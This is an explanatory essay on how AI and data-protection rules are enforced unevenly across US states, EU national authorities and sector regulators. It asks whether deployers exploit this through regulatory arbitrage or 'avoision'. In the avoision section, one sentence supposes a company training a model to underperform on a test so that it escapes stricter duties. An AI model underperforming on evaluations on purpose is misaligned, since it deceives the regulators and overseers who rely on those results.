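# Uneven Enforcement of AI Rules Across States, Regions and Sector Regulators, and Whether Deployers Exploit It

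## Who enforces AI rules when oversight is divided

No single authority enforces the rules on artificial intelligence. In the United States, most laws written specifically for AI come from states and a few cities, and state attorneys general (each state's chief legal officer) or local agencies enforce them. The European Union's laws apply to all its members, but national authorities do most of the enforcing. Regulators of a single sector, such as medical devices or road vehicles, oversee the AI in products they already regulate. These bodies differ in money, staff and willingness to enforce the rules, so conduct that brings a fine in one place may go unpunished in another. It is disputed whether organisations that use AI exploit these differences, and whether people are less safe as a result.

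Suppose a retail chain uses the same software, set up the same way, to score job applicants in two cities. Both cities require a yearly bias audit and a notice to every applicant. In the first city, an agency requests the audit reports, checks them and fines employers who have none. In the second, the office responsible has no staff for the task and waits for complaints. It receives few, because applicants who never got the notice do not know that software rejected them. The chain has the same legal duty in both cities but a practical reason to comply only in the first. It could skip the audit in the second city, or move its recruiting office there if the law applied according to the office's location rather than the applicant's. It could also audit the tool once and use it everywhere, because running two hiring processes costs more than running one.

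### Deployers and providers

The chain in this example is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system on or for other people. The software company is a provider, an organisation that builds a system or puts it on the market. US state laws usually call a provider a "developer". Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. However, *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that when a company outsources development, it is unclear how much control over the contractor makes the company a provider.

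Colorado distinguishes developers from deployers differently than the EU does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. An employer that builds a scoring tool purely for its own use is a deployer but not a developer under that law, though it appears to be both under the EU definitions. An employer that buys a general tool and deliberately reworks it for hiring can become a developer in Colorado too.

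A company's duties depend on whether the law classes it as a developer or a deployer. In Colorado, a developer must give its customers documentation on intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations. The deployer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, explain an adverse decision within thirty days, let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Deployers also have less choice than providers over where they operate, because a shop, a hospital or a taxi fleet has to be where its customers are, while a software company can sell from almost anywhere.

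### A rule and its enforcement

Enforcement intensity is the quantity that matters to a deployer deciding whether to comply with a rule. It combines the likelihood that a breach will be discovered and punished with the severity of the punishment.

Colorado's AI law allows large penalties but provides limited means of enforcing them. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the law gives applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company gets sixty days to fix it before any court action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's department of law $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4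 of a full-time position. The department already has consumer protection staff, so it can do more than that figure suggests, but the funding is still small for a law that covers employers and lenders across the state.

If a breach has a one in a hundred chance of ending in the full $20,000 penalty, its expected cost to the company is $200. If the chance is one in two, the expected cost under the same statute is $10,000. These odds are invented, and nobody can know the true ones yet because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

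New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is a bias-audit law much like the one in the example. The head of the agency that enforces it told city council members that the agency lacked expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). A state audit later that year found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

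Illinois relies less on one office. Since January 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employees, or to use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal without giving notice. The state's Department of Human Rights writes the detailed rules. People can also file a charge or sue in state court, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, because the legislature added the AI provisions to an older act that allows it. A private right of action like this keeps enforcement going when the agency is short of staff, but it doesn't help applicants who don't know that software was involved.

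### Three ways of dividing oversight

US states and cities write their own laws and enforce them in their own courts. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls the states "regulators of first resort" and counts at least nineteen with comprehensive privacy laws, most of which already regulate automated decisions or profiling. State attorneys general do most of the enforcing, and they can investigate and sue even in states without an AI law. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes them applying consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and professional licensing law to AI.

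Some attorneys general are adding capacity to enforce AI rules. New York's created a dedicated AI unit in November 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The same week, the California Attorney General's office announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The lawsuit targets a provider, and the New York unit's main task is to enforce a law on the safety of advanced models, which also concerns providers. Both are therefore little evidence of how strictly these offices will enforce rules against deployers such as employers and hospitals.

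State AI laws are less of a patchwork than they are reputed to be. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an advocacy piece against a federal ban on state AI laws, counted 1,065 AI bills active in the states in 2025, of which governors signed 219. Many of those bills set up task forces or covered a single sector. A tracker limited to general rules for private organisations listed 56 bills, 6 of which had passed. For a typical deployer, the main difference was between a few states with a general AI rule and many with none. Congress could displace state laws altogether (preemption), though the main proposal was still a discussion draft in November 2026.

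The EU has one privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but divides its enforcement by territory. The GDPR applies to hiring software through Article 22, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Most member countries have one independent data protection authority to enforce the law. In Germany each federal state has its own, and these state authorities supervise most private companies. The authorities can demand information, order a company to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a company's conduct crosses borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case (the "one-stop-shop"). The AI Act also leaves much of the work to national bodies, called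 market surveillance authorities. National authorities can also set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes in which a provider tests a system under an agreed plan.

When oversight is divided by sector, a product's legal category determines who regulates it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale and can order recalls. In Europe, states designate notified bodies, often private organisations, to certify devices. For vehicles, a US federal agency sets safety standards and can force recalls, while states set the terms on which self-driving cars may use their roads. Colorado's law exempts medical devices under FDA oversight. If a Denver hospital uses one AI system to rank nurses' job applications and another to read scans, it answers to the state attorney general for the first, while the FDA oversees the second, mainly through its manufacturer.

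These divisions overlap because one system may process personal data, generate content and make decisions about people. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that having a separate enforcer for each of these legal domains leaves reporting routes unclear and makes conflicts over jurisdiction more likely.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about divided oversight is easier to test when it is broken into steps:

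1. Authorities enforce with different intensity.
2. A deployer can choose which authority it answers to.
3. Choosing the lenient one pays, and deployers do it.
4. The result is less safety than even enforcement would give.

Few people deny that AI rules are enforced unevenly, but it is hard to establish how unevenly. An authority that issues few fines may be inactive, or it may oversee companies that comply.

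Whether a deployer can avoid a given authority depends on what legally ties it to that authority. Colorado's law protects job applicants who live in the state, along with anyone whom a company doing business there assesses for an opportunity there. An employer that moved its head office to Texas would still be covered unless it stopped hiring Coloradans. Where the tie is the head office itself, as with the GDPR's lead authority, a company can at least in theory choose its regulator by choosing where to locate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some commentators read the broad reach of the AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating.

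The third premise makes two claims, that deployers have an incentive to exploit uneven enforcement and that they do exploit it, and people often infer the second from the first. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts, "Providers will exploit perceived differences to play AI sandbox arbitrage". This forecast concerns providers choosing among test programmes. Regulatory arbitrage by deployers, meaning lawfully changing where or how they operate to face a more lenient rule or enforcer, needs separate evidence. Moving and running different versions of a product both cost money. Kohler describes two patterns that point the opposite way, the "Brussels effect" and the "California effect", in which the rules of one large, strict market become the standard elsewhere. A deployer that finds a strict market too costly may also withdraw from it, which avoids the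 strict regulator but does not give the deployer a lenient one for the customers it leaves behind.

The fourth premise depends on what "even" means. If a country with one strict and one lax authority replaced them with two lax ones, enforcement would be even but people would be worse off. Uneven enforcement should therefore be compared with even enforcement at a stated level, such as the same total budget spread in proportion to risk. The premise can also hold when the second and third fail. If no deployer moves, applicants in the lax city of the opening example still get less protection than applicants in the strict one. That harm calls for a better-funded agency, while harm from deployers relocating calls for a different legal tie or a common enforcer.

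### Governments that compete

In the four-step argument, deployers move while the rules stay the same. A related worry is that governments relax rules or enforcement to attract or keep business and their neighbours follow, which is usually called a race to the bottom. This can happen without any company relocating, because a believable threat to leave or a governor's hope of new jobs may be enough.

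*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, lists competing with other states to be at the forefront of technology among the motivations behind that policy. This doesn't establish that states are racing to weaken their safeguards, since a state can compete with tax breaks or research money instead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar dynamic at the national level, where appeals to rivalry between countries make leniency look patriotic. Its examples include OpenAI's argument to the US government that state rules could hinder American competitiveness. *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert, 2025) adds that states are likely to be less able than a national government to resist industry pressure.

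### The case for divided oversight

Many people with differing politics think the division is worth keeping. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* argues that states should test ideas and learn from failure. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025) responds to a call to override state laws on AI and self-driving cars, arguing that state policies are crucial to effective federal regulation. Hung (2026) also argues against excluding states, drawing on telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy.

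Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) makes the fullest case for divided authority. He grants that a single national policy is appealing, but it requires agreement on what to optimise for, which the United States is far from reaching. Until it does, he argues, divided authority ensures that nobody has unchecked control. He claims that the system adapts and recovers well, though he does not assume that states will get it right. He also argues that too little friction can be as dangerous as too much.

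Local knowledge is another argument for state and local oversight. *Future of AI is in the states* stresses that states have their own economies, cultures and political contexts. An official who knows a city's roads or its employers may spot trouble that a distant agency would miss. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) is sympathetic to the states' role, but it describes regulatory fragmentation among them as well as experiment.

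The argument that states can experiment justifies different rules better than it justifies uneven enforcement. If a state passes a bias-audit law and never checks whether employers obey it, other states learn almost nothing about whether bias audits work. The argument that one authority may catch what another missed is stronger, but it applies only where two authorities have power over the same conduct. If an employer uses the same hiring tool in Illinois and Colorado, both states have a chance to notice a fault. Where the law assigns a deployer to a single authority, there may be no other authority to step in.

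The two camps directly contradict each other on industry influence. Rubenstein, quoted in *Call for State Regulation of AI*, holds that decentralised government is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". Kennedy and his co-authors expect states to be easier for industry to influence. Both can be right, because a single state is probably easier to influence than the federal government, though all fifty together are harder. A deployer that can choose its authority needs only one that is easily influenced, but otherwise it has to win over every state where it does business.

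## How uneven enforcement is measured

Two authorities can treat the same conduct differently for four reasons: their rules differ, they interpret the same rule differently, one has less money and staff, or one is less willing to use its powers. The reason matters because extra funding helps an authority with too few inspectors but does little for one that is reluctant to impose fines. Most AI laws are too new to have a record of penalties to compare. The GDPR has applied since 2018 in thirty countries, so most of the evidence on whether authorities enforce with different intensity comes from data protection.

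### Rules, readings, capacity and will

Different rules are the easiest cause of uneven enforcement to spot. An employer that scores applicants with software has duties in Colorado that it doesn't have in a state without an AI law, however well either state funds its attorney general. Even the GDPR leaves some rules to national law. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) notes, for example, that Denmark's data protection authority can only recommend the amount of a fine, and the courts decide.

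Authorities also disagree about what a shared rule means. In December 2021 the French authority fined Google and Meta because their cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking, had no button for refusing next to the one for accepting. Under the Italian authority's guidance, however, a visitor's first action should serve to give consent, never to refuse it. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of contradictory national guidelines. A website that follows the Italian guidance could break the law as the French authority interprets it.

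Capacity varies too. Most data protection authorities struggle with too little money, too few staff and a growing workload, according to FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, a summary of research by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Austria's authority announced that it would restrict its activities after budget cuts, and Germany spends about twice as much per head on the same work, as noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA* reports. (noyb is an Austrian campaign group that brings GDPR complaints against companies and often criticises the authorities for inaction.)

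Willingness is the hardest of the four to observe. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that a lack of resources does not seem to explain weak enforcement across the EU either, because the authorities' combined budget doubled between 2016 and 2022, to more than €320 million (Agence Europe, *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*). These figures suggest unwillingness but do not prove it, because the GDPR gave the authorities many new tasks in the middle of that period and a large case can take years to reach a fine. The British example is clearer. DLA Piper describes the UK regulator's approach as "less is best", except on data security, and in November 2025 more than seventy civil liberties groups, academics and privacy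 advocates called for a parliamentary inquiry into what they saw as a collapse in enforcement.

An enforcement office may open few cases because it lacks money or because it has other priorities, so inactivity alone, such as that over New York City's hiring-tool law, doesn't reveal its cause. An authority's reasons can be unclear even when it acts. Italian, French and Greek authorities penalised Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, for the way it collected and used images of people's faces. In 2023 the Austrian authority also found that the company had broken the GDPR and ordered it to delete the data, but did not fine it. The authority may have thought a fine legally unnecessary, pointless against a company with no office in the EU, or not worth the effort.

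### What the usual measures miss

Budgets and staff numbers measure an authority's capacity to enforce. Dividing them by population makes large and small countries comparable, but this can mislead when an authority's cases affect people in other countries. According to figures in PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025*, Ireland's authority has one staff member for every 30,700 inhabitants, about fourteen times as many per person as Italy's, which has one for every 443,000. But Ireland's 175 staff lead cases against technology companies whose users live all over the EU, and for the EU's roughly 450 million people, that is one staff member for every 2.6 million. Staffing is also a poor guide to activity. Portugal has one staff member for every 295,000 people, a better ratio than Italy's, yet its authority issued 2 fines in 2025 while Italy's issued 190.

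The number of cases an authority opens is closer to actual enforcement, but it depends on who complains and on what the authority counts as a case. Data breach notifications show how much reporting habits can vary. Under the GDPR, organisations must report many losses of personal data to the authority themselves. According to DLA Piper's partly extrapolated figures, the Dutch authority received about 224 such reports per 100,000 inhabitants in the year to January 2026, and the Italian authority about 4. Dutch organisations are unlikely to lose data 55 times as often as Italian ones, so they probably report a larger share of their losses, which is itself a form of compliance.

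Another measure is the share of cases that end in a fine. For 2018 to 2023, noyb put the average at 1.3%, with Slovakia highest at 6.84%, Ireland at 0.26%, France at 0.10% and the Netherlands lowest at 0.03%. The Dutch authority was the most lenient in the EU on this measure, but in 2024 it fined Uber €290 million, one of the ten largest GDPR fines recorded in *Numbers and Figures* (2026), a count of published decisions by the law firm CMS. A low percentage can mean that an authority is lenient, or that it logs every minor complaint and concentrates on a few big targets.

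The share of breaches that an authority finds would be a better guide than any of these, but calculating it requires knowing how many breaches there are. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) notes that there are no aggregate statistics on firms' compliance with the GDPR.

The same gap makes the expected fine hard to estimate, because nobody knows the chance of a penalty. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) uses expected fines to explain how online advertising companies behaved under the EU's earlier data protection law. Both the chance of enforcement and the maximum fine were low, so some companies may have decided it was rational to break the rules for profit. The GDPR greatly raised the maximum fine, but the paper argues that the possibility of high fines is not enough, and largely attributes the industry's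 continuing breaches to weak enforcement. The expected fine also leaves out orders to delete data or stop processing it, which can cost a company more than the fine.

### Why fine totals mislead

Fines are the easiest figures to compare, and DLA Piper ranks countries by them in a league table that Ireland leads. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate their work, publishes official figures. A table in its annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, lists 2,161 fines in thirty countries, worth about €1.16 billion in total. The report's text gives a total about €15 million lower. Four of those countries show how much the ranking depends on the measure used. Averages are the total divided by the number of fines.

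| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total value | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530,773,000 | €132,693,250 |
| France | 84 | €486,854,500 | €5,795,887 |
| Germany | 499 | €48,117,083 | €96,427 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €468,953 | €865 |

Ireland is the strictest of the four and Slovakia the most lenient when they are ranked by the total or average amount of their fines, but ranking them by number of fines exactly reverses the order. Ireland and Slovakia have about the same population, so population does not explain the difference.

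Ireland's position depends on a single fine of €530 million, imposed on TikTok over transfers of personal data to China. The other three Irish fines total €773,000, an average of about €258,000. Without the TikTok case, Ireland's total for the year would have been slightly below Bulgaria's. The Irish authority can impose fines as large as TikTok's because many of the largest technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland and the GDPR's maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover. An authority that mostly oversees small local firms could hardly impose such fines, however strict it was.

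Slovakia's average fine of €865 is just as hard to interpret. The authority may be actively punishing breaches that other countries ignore, or it may habitually close minor cases with a token fine. According to CMS, Sweden's authority concentrates more on advice, reprimands and warnings before it fines anyone. It issued 3 fines in 2025, but that count doesn't show how many Swedish companies changed their conduct after a warning.

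The totals also differ in what they count. DLA Piper could not separate French fines under the GDPR from those under other laws, such as the rules on cookies, so its figure for France may be too high to compare fairly with others. DLA Piper also leaves out a €3 million Estonian fine that is under appeal, while the EDPB's total of €3.1 million for Estonia appears to include it. Some authorities keep their fines confidential. CMS added 440 fines to its database in the year to March 2026, about a fifth of the number in the official table for 2025. Slovakia issued 542 fines in 2025, more than the database lists for Italy, Romania or Poland since 2018.

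Even if the figures were perfect, the same total in fines could affect companies differently. Imagine two countries, each with 10,000 companies that break the same rule. One authority imposes 500 fines of €1,000, and the other imposes a single fine of €500,000. The total is the same in both countries, as is the expected fine of €50 per company. But a small company in the first country probably knows somebody who has had to pay, while one in the second may reasonably assume that the authority will never pursue it.

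### Measuring compliance instead of fines

Because fines are a means to compliance, some researchers measure compliance directly. Dimova and colleagues used software to check whether cookie banners let visitors refuse tracking, using archived copies of 11,364 websites from thirty countries between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the sites that had a banner throughout, the share that let visitors either accept or refuse rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. By the end of the period, the share was 60.61% in Denmark, 41.98% in France and 14.13% in Lithuania, although the GDPR required freely given consent in all three.

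The researchers then compared compliance with what each authority had done. Countries with more cookie cases tended to have better banners (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match), and the correlation with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Fines matched compliance less neatly. Denmark had the best banners, although the researchers found no cookie fines there. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases and no guidance, but ranked slightly above France, whose authority had imposed €645 million in fines. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement in one country can improve compliance in others, which would make sense where the same companies run websites in several countries.

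These correlations don't prove that the authorities caused the differences. A country that cares about privacy may have both an active authority and careful companies. The software also missed nearly half of the banners that the researchers found by hand. The French data are more informative because they show when compliance changed. It rose sharply in the months after the fines on Google and Meta, but not after the French authority issued its recommendation on cookies in 2020 or when the grace period ended in March 2021. This fits the idea that companies wait to see whether an authority means to enforce a rule. However, one of the researchers works for the French authority, so they had some interest in that result.

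### One law and sixteen German budgets

Ideally, two authorities would examine the same company in turn, as federal and state supervisors do with some American banks. The German states offer the nearest equivalent in data protection. Companies all over Germany face the same GDPR, and each answers to the authority of the state where it has its central administration. State parliaments set the authorities' budgets, which in 2018 ranged from less than €0.25 per inhabitant to more than €1.50, with Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg the best funded. The authorities meet regularly to agree on how to interpret the law. Comparing states therefore removes differences in the rules and reduces differences in interpretation, leaving mainly differences in the authorities' capacity and willingness to enforce.

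Gambato and colleagues used this arrangement to test whether an authority's resources affect how firms behave. They collected 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted online between 2014 and mid-2021. Every firm had at least one policy from before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and one from after, so the researchers could compare each firm with its own earlier conduct.

The GDPR requires a privacy policy to include certain facts, such as the legal basis for using the data and how long the firm will keep it, and to be written in clear and plain language. An inspector can quickly check whether the facts are included but has to judge whether the language is plain, so an understaffed authority is likely to neglect the language requirement.

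*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), the longer paper behind the study, models the firm's decision as a game between firm and inspector. In an invented example, a privacy policy is worth 100 to the firm if no authority challenges it and nothing if one does, and each of the two requirements, listing the facts and writing plainly, costs 30 to meet. A firm that meets both keeps 40. A firm that lists the facts but writes badly keeps 70 if the authority never inspects the language. If the authority does inspect it and catches bad writing 60% of the time, that firm can expect only 0.4 × 70 = 28, so it does better by writing plainly. In general, where an authority inspects both requirements and catches bad writing with probability *p*, the firm does better by writing plainly as long as each requirement costs less than *p* / (1 + *p*) of the policy's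 value, which is 37.5% when *p* is 0.6.

To measure plain language, the researchers used the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 180 − (average words per sentence) − 58.5 × (average syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier texts. A policy with 20 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37, close to the average of 36.4 before the GDPR. Anything below 50 counts as difficult, and the German text of the GDPR scores 8.8. The researchers chose the formula partly because several US states use its English version to regulate insurance contracts. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so an evasive policy written in short words and sentences would score well.

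After the GDPR took effect, the average readability score fell by 3 to 4%. It fell in all sixteen states, and almost twice as far in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania as in Rhineland-Palatinate. Policies also became two to three times as long, so firms may have had more to explain. The result also depends on the formula used. Of the 33 readability formulas tested, 22 showed a decline and 7 an improvement.

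The readability score fell slightly less where authorities had more money and staff, which Gambato and colleagues interpret as firms responding to the enforcement they expect. The estimates by Ganglmair and colleagues imply that each extra euro of budget per firm reduced the fall by about 0.02 percentage points. In 2018 budgets ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would shrink the fall from about 4.1% to 3.3%, a difference of 0.3 points on the score. The same calculation with staff numbers gives about half a point. Funding had no significant effect on how many of the required facts firms disclosed, as the model predicts for a requirement that even a poorly funded authority can check.

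The statistical support is thin. Both funding results are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong up to one time in ten. Neither money nor staff made a significant difference on a second readability formula, which was chosen because it best matched about 4,000 human judgements of which of two passages was easier to read. The same regressions also link larger budgets to slightly less readable policies before the GDPR applied, and the later improvement offsets only part of that. The ranking of states doesn't follow funding closely either. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, which had the steepest fall, is in the better-funded north-east, while Rhineland-Palatinate is in the south-west, where budgets were lower.

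A comparison between industries gives the idea some independent support. Ganglmair and colleagues used the UK regulator's past cases as a guide to which industries German authorities were likely to watch. The score fell by 3.2% in the industries with the most British cases per firm and by 4.5% in those with none. Industries with a medium number of cases had the largest fall, 4.8%, so the pattern isn't smooth.

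Together with the French cookie data, this makes it plausible that firms adjust to the enforcement they expect, even under the same law. The German budgets show that enforcement capacity differs widely, but there is much weaker evidence that those differences change what firms do, at least for a requirement as vague as using plain language.

The study measured how firms behaved in the states where they were already based. It did not test whether any moved to a state with a poorer authority. About 62% of the firms had fewer than ten employees, and a business that small is unlikely to move its head office over a privacy policy. Readability is also a weak measure of safety. People who can't understand a policy are less able to object to what a company does with their data, but a readability score doesn't show whether the company keeps that data secure or whether its software treats them fairly.

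## What regulatory arbitrage is and which legal ties allow it

A deployer that expects weak enforcement can save effort simply by doing less than the law requires. To engage in regulatory arbitrage, it must first bring itself under a more lenient authority or rule. The argument's second premise is that deployers can do this.

### A definition

Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on what the term "regulatory arbitrage" covers. He traces it to discussions of offshore finance and objects to applying it to every kind of legal avoidance, partly because doing so encourages the belief that all regulation is futile.

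On a narrower definition, regulatory arbitrage means lawfully rearranging where or how one operates to come under a more lenient rule or enforcer. Riles (2016) argues in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* that for this to work, the old and new arrangements must be close substitutes, so that customers get much the same thing from either. The legal difference between them must also be fairly stable and large enough to leave a profit after the cost of rearranging. Her example is a swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments. It is worth the same to an investor whether the bank books it in New York or Dubai, so a lasting legal advantage in Dubai is a reason to book it there.

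Regulatory arbitrage can occur even when two jurisdictions have the same rules. Riles also counts cases in which both prohibit a transaction but punish it differently, or in which the odds of a prosecution or lawsuit differ. A deployer could therefore move to a state with identical AI laws because the attorney general there never enforces them. The move would be lawful arbitrage, but if the deployer then ignored the new state's law, that would be an ordinary breach.

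Riles distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences in how the law classifies similar things. An offshore investment firm can use both to avoid the rules on how much capital banks must hold, because it is abroad and is not legally a bank. An AI deployer would engage in jurisdictional arbitrage by moving an office and in categorical arbitrage by redescribing a product.

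Neither kind is always harmful. Some legal differences, such as accounting practices that survive out of habit, protect nobody in particular, and Riles thinks markets may be better off if traders find a way around them. *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) likewise concludes that getting seemingly contradictory classifications from two regulators is not necessarily a problem. Evidence that deployers engage in arbitrage would therefore support the third premise of the argument, but the fourth, about safety, would need separate evidence.

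### Other responses to a strict rule

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, model regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule for conduct on its territory and companies comply, withdraw or "evade". The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct elsewhere. Evasion here means moving an activity to a place with less onerous rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original country. Lawyers usually reserve that word for breaking the law, and this practice is closer to arbitrage.

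Google Books is one of their examples. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Europeans could use the service, but EU copyright law did not apply to scanning done in America.

Other responses can look similar from outside:

- **Plain breach.** An employer that stays in a city and skips the required bias audit has rearranged nothing. It is betting that nobody will check.
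- **Withdrawal.** Google and Meta left China rather than meet some of its regulatory requirements.
- **Following the strictest rule everywhere.** Apple put USB-C connectors on its new iPhones worldwide after the EU required them, although it could have kept its older connector elsewhere.
- **Changing the rule.** Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, uses "regulatory entrepreneurship" for businesses whose plans depend on a change in the law.

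One company can combine several of these. Pollman describes Uber as arbitraging employment law, by arranging its drivers' work so that it could call them independent contractors, while trying to change taxi law. Taxi rules were unfavorable in most places, and operating only where they were favorable would have kept the company too small to attract the investment it wanted. Companies that would gain little from arbitrage may gain more from lobbying, so if few companies relocate, that doesn't mean they have accepted the rules.

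Lancieri and colleagues judge evasion, as they define it, to be "relatively rare", even among companies that deliver digital goods. This is an informed impression, since they do not count cases. They think evasion is rare partly because companies expect governments to respond by extending the law. In a shorter summary, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold add that evasion can persist where governments lack the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes. Both problems are also among the causes of uneven enforcement in data protection.

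### Avoision under the EU AI Act

Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* applies the idea to the EU's AI Act and limits avoision to conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense.

The paper sorts such conduct by how much of the Act a company avoids. A company may try to stay outside the Act's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create comparable plants that fell outside the legal definition. A company may also fit itself into an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Japan used a research exemption in the whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Or a company may accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. Chrysler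 designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced less burdensome environmental rules than a passenger car.

The choice of category matters to deployers because providers have the heaviest duties. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. It could adapt the system through written instructions instead of retraining part of it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the system behaved as it would have after retraining. Providers have the opposite incentive, and can describe a system's intended purpose very narrowly so that a customer is more likely to go beyond it and become the provider in their place.

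These are predictions based largely on precedents from other fields. The paper found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which was still new in 2025. According to the paper, courts might read the Act in ways that make some of the strategies implausible.

Avoision and arbitrage overlap but are not the same. An AI company that trains a model to underperform on a test in order to escape stricter duties may be engaging in avoision, but it is hard to describe this as choosing a regulator. If a deployer moves to a state whose legislature chose lighter rules to attract business, that is arbitrage, but it may not defeat the intent of either state's law.

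### Three hard cases

A company may move for tax reasons and gain a lenient regulator by accident. Under the definition above, this is not regulatory arbitrage of the AI or privacy rules, because the company did not move to escape them. But the people affected get the same weak protection whatever the motive, and motives are hard to separate when a country offers both low taxes and lenient regulation. Lancieri and colleagues describe Ireland as having historically pitched itself as a low-tax, low-regulation location within the EU, so OpenAI's Irish establishment also raises the question of motive.

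How a company responds to a rule change is better evidence of its motives. According to Pollman, Facebook had managed the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to benefit from low corporate taxes. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, it changed its terms so that the data would be handled by its US headquarters, where privacy laws were less strict. The service stayed the same and the timing matched the new law, so this was arbitrage even if the original move to Ireland was not.

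Launching first where permits are quick is harder to classify. While US aviation rules were restrictive and permits for drone tests took a long time, Amazon moved its drone research to Canada and the UK, and it could use the findings at home. A robotaxi service is more tied to its location, because a passenger in San Francisco can't use a ride offered in Phoenix. When Uber moved its self-driving tests to Arizona, it could use the findings elsewhere, but the risks stayed on Arizona's roads. The reason a permit is quick also matters. An authority with plenty of staff may run the same checks in less time, and a company that chooses it for that reason is not seeking leniency.

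The AI Act's sandboxes may let companies use a quick permission from one member country in others. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission can issue guidelines to ensure that participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects across the EU. Such guidelines would prevent fragmentation, but they would also give companies more reason to choose an easy sandbox, because its benefits would apply in every member country.

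The last case is a company that relabels a medical tool as a wellness product. If it removes the function that diagnoses illness, it is selling a different product and has a good claim to the lighter rules. If it changes only the label, whether that is lawful depends on how the law defines a medical device. Relabelling may be lawful categorical arbitrage if the definition is based on the maker's claims, but the company is probably breaking the law if the definition is based on what the product does.

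### When moving pays

Economists often treat compliance as a gamble, an approach that goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Let *c* be the yearly cost of complying, *p* the chance that an authority finds and sanctions a breach in a given year, and *F* the size of the sanction. A deployer that cares only about money complies if

*c* < *p* × *F*

Suppose compliance costs $400,000 a year and two states have the same law with the same $5 million sanction. In the strict state, *p* is 0.2, so breaking the law has an expected cost of $1 million a year and the deployer complies. In the lax state, *p* is 0.01, so the expected cost is only $50,000 a year and the deployer breaks the law. Moving from the strict state to the lax one therefore saves the deployer $350,000 a year.

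A deployer moves if moving costs less than it saves. If relocation costs $2 million once, the deployer needs almost six years to earn it back, ignoring interest. Enforcement in the new state has to stay lax for that long, and a newly elected attorney general could tighten it sooner.

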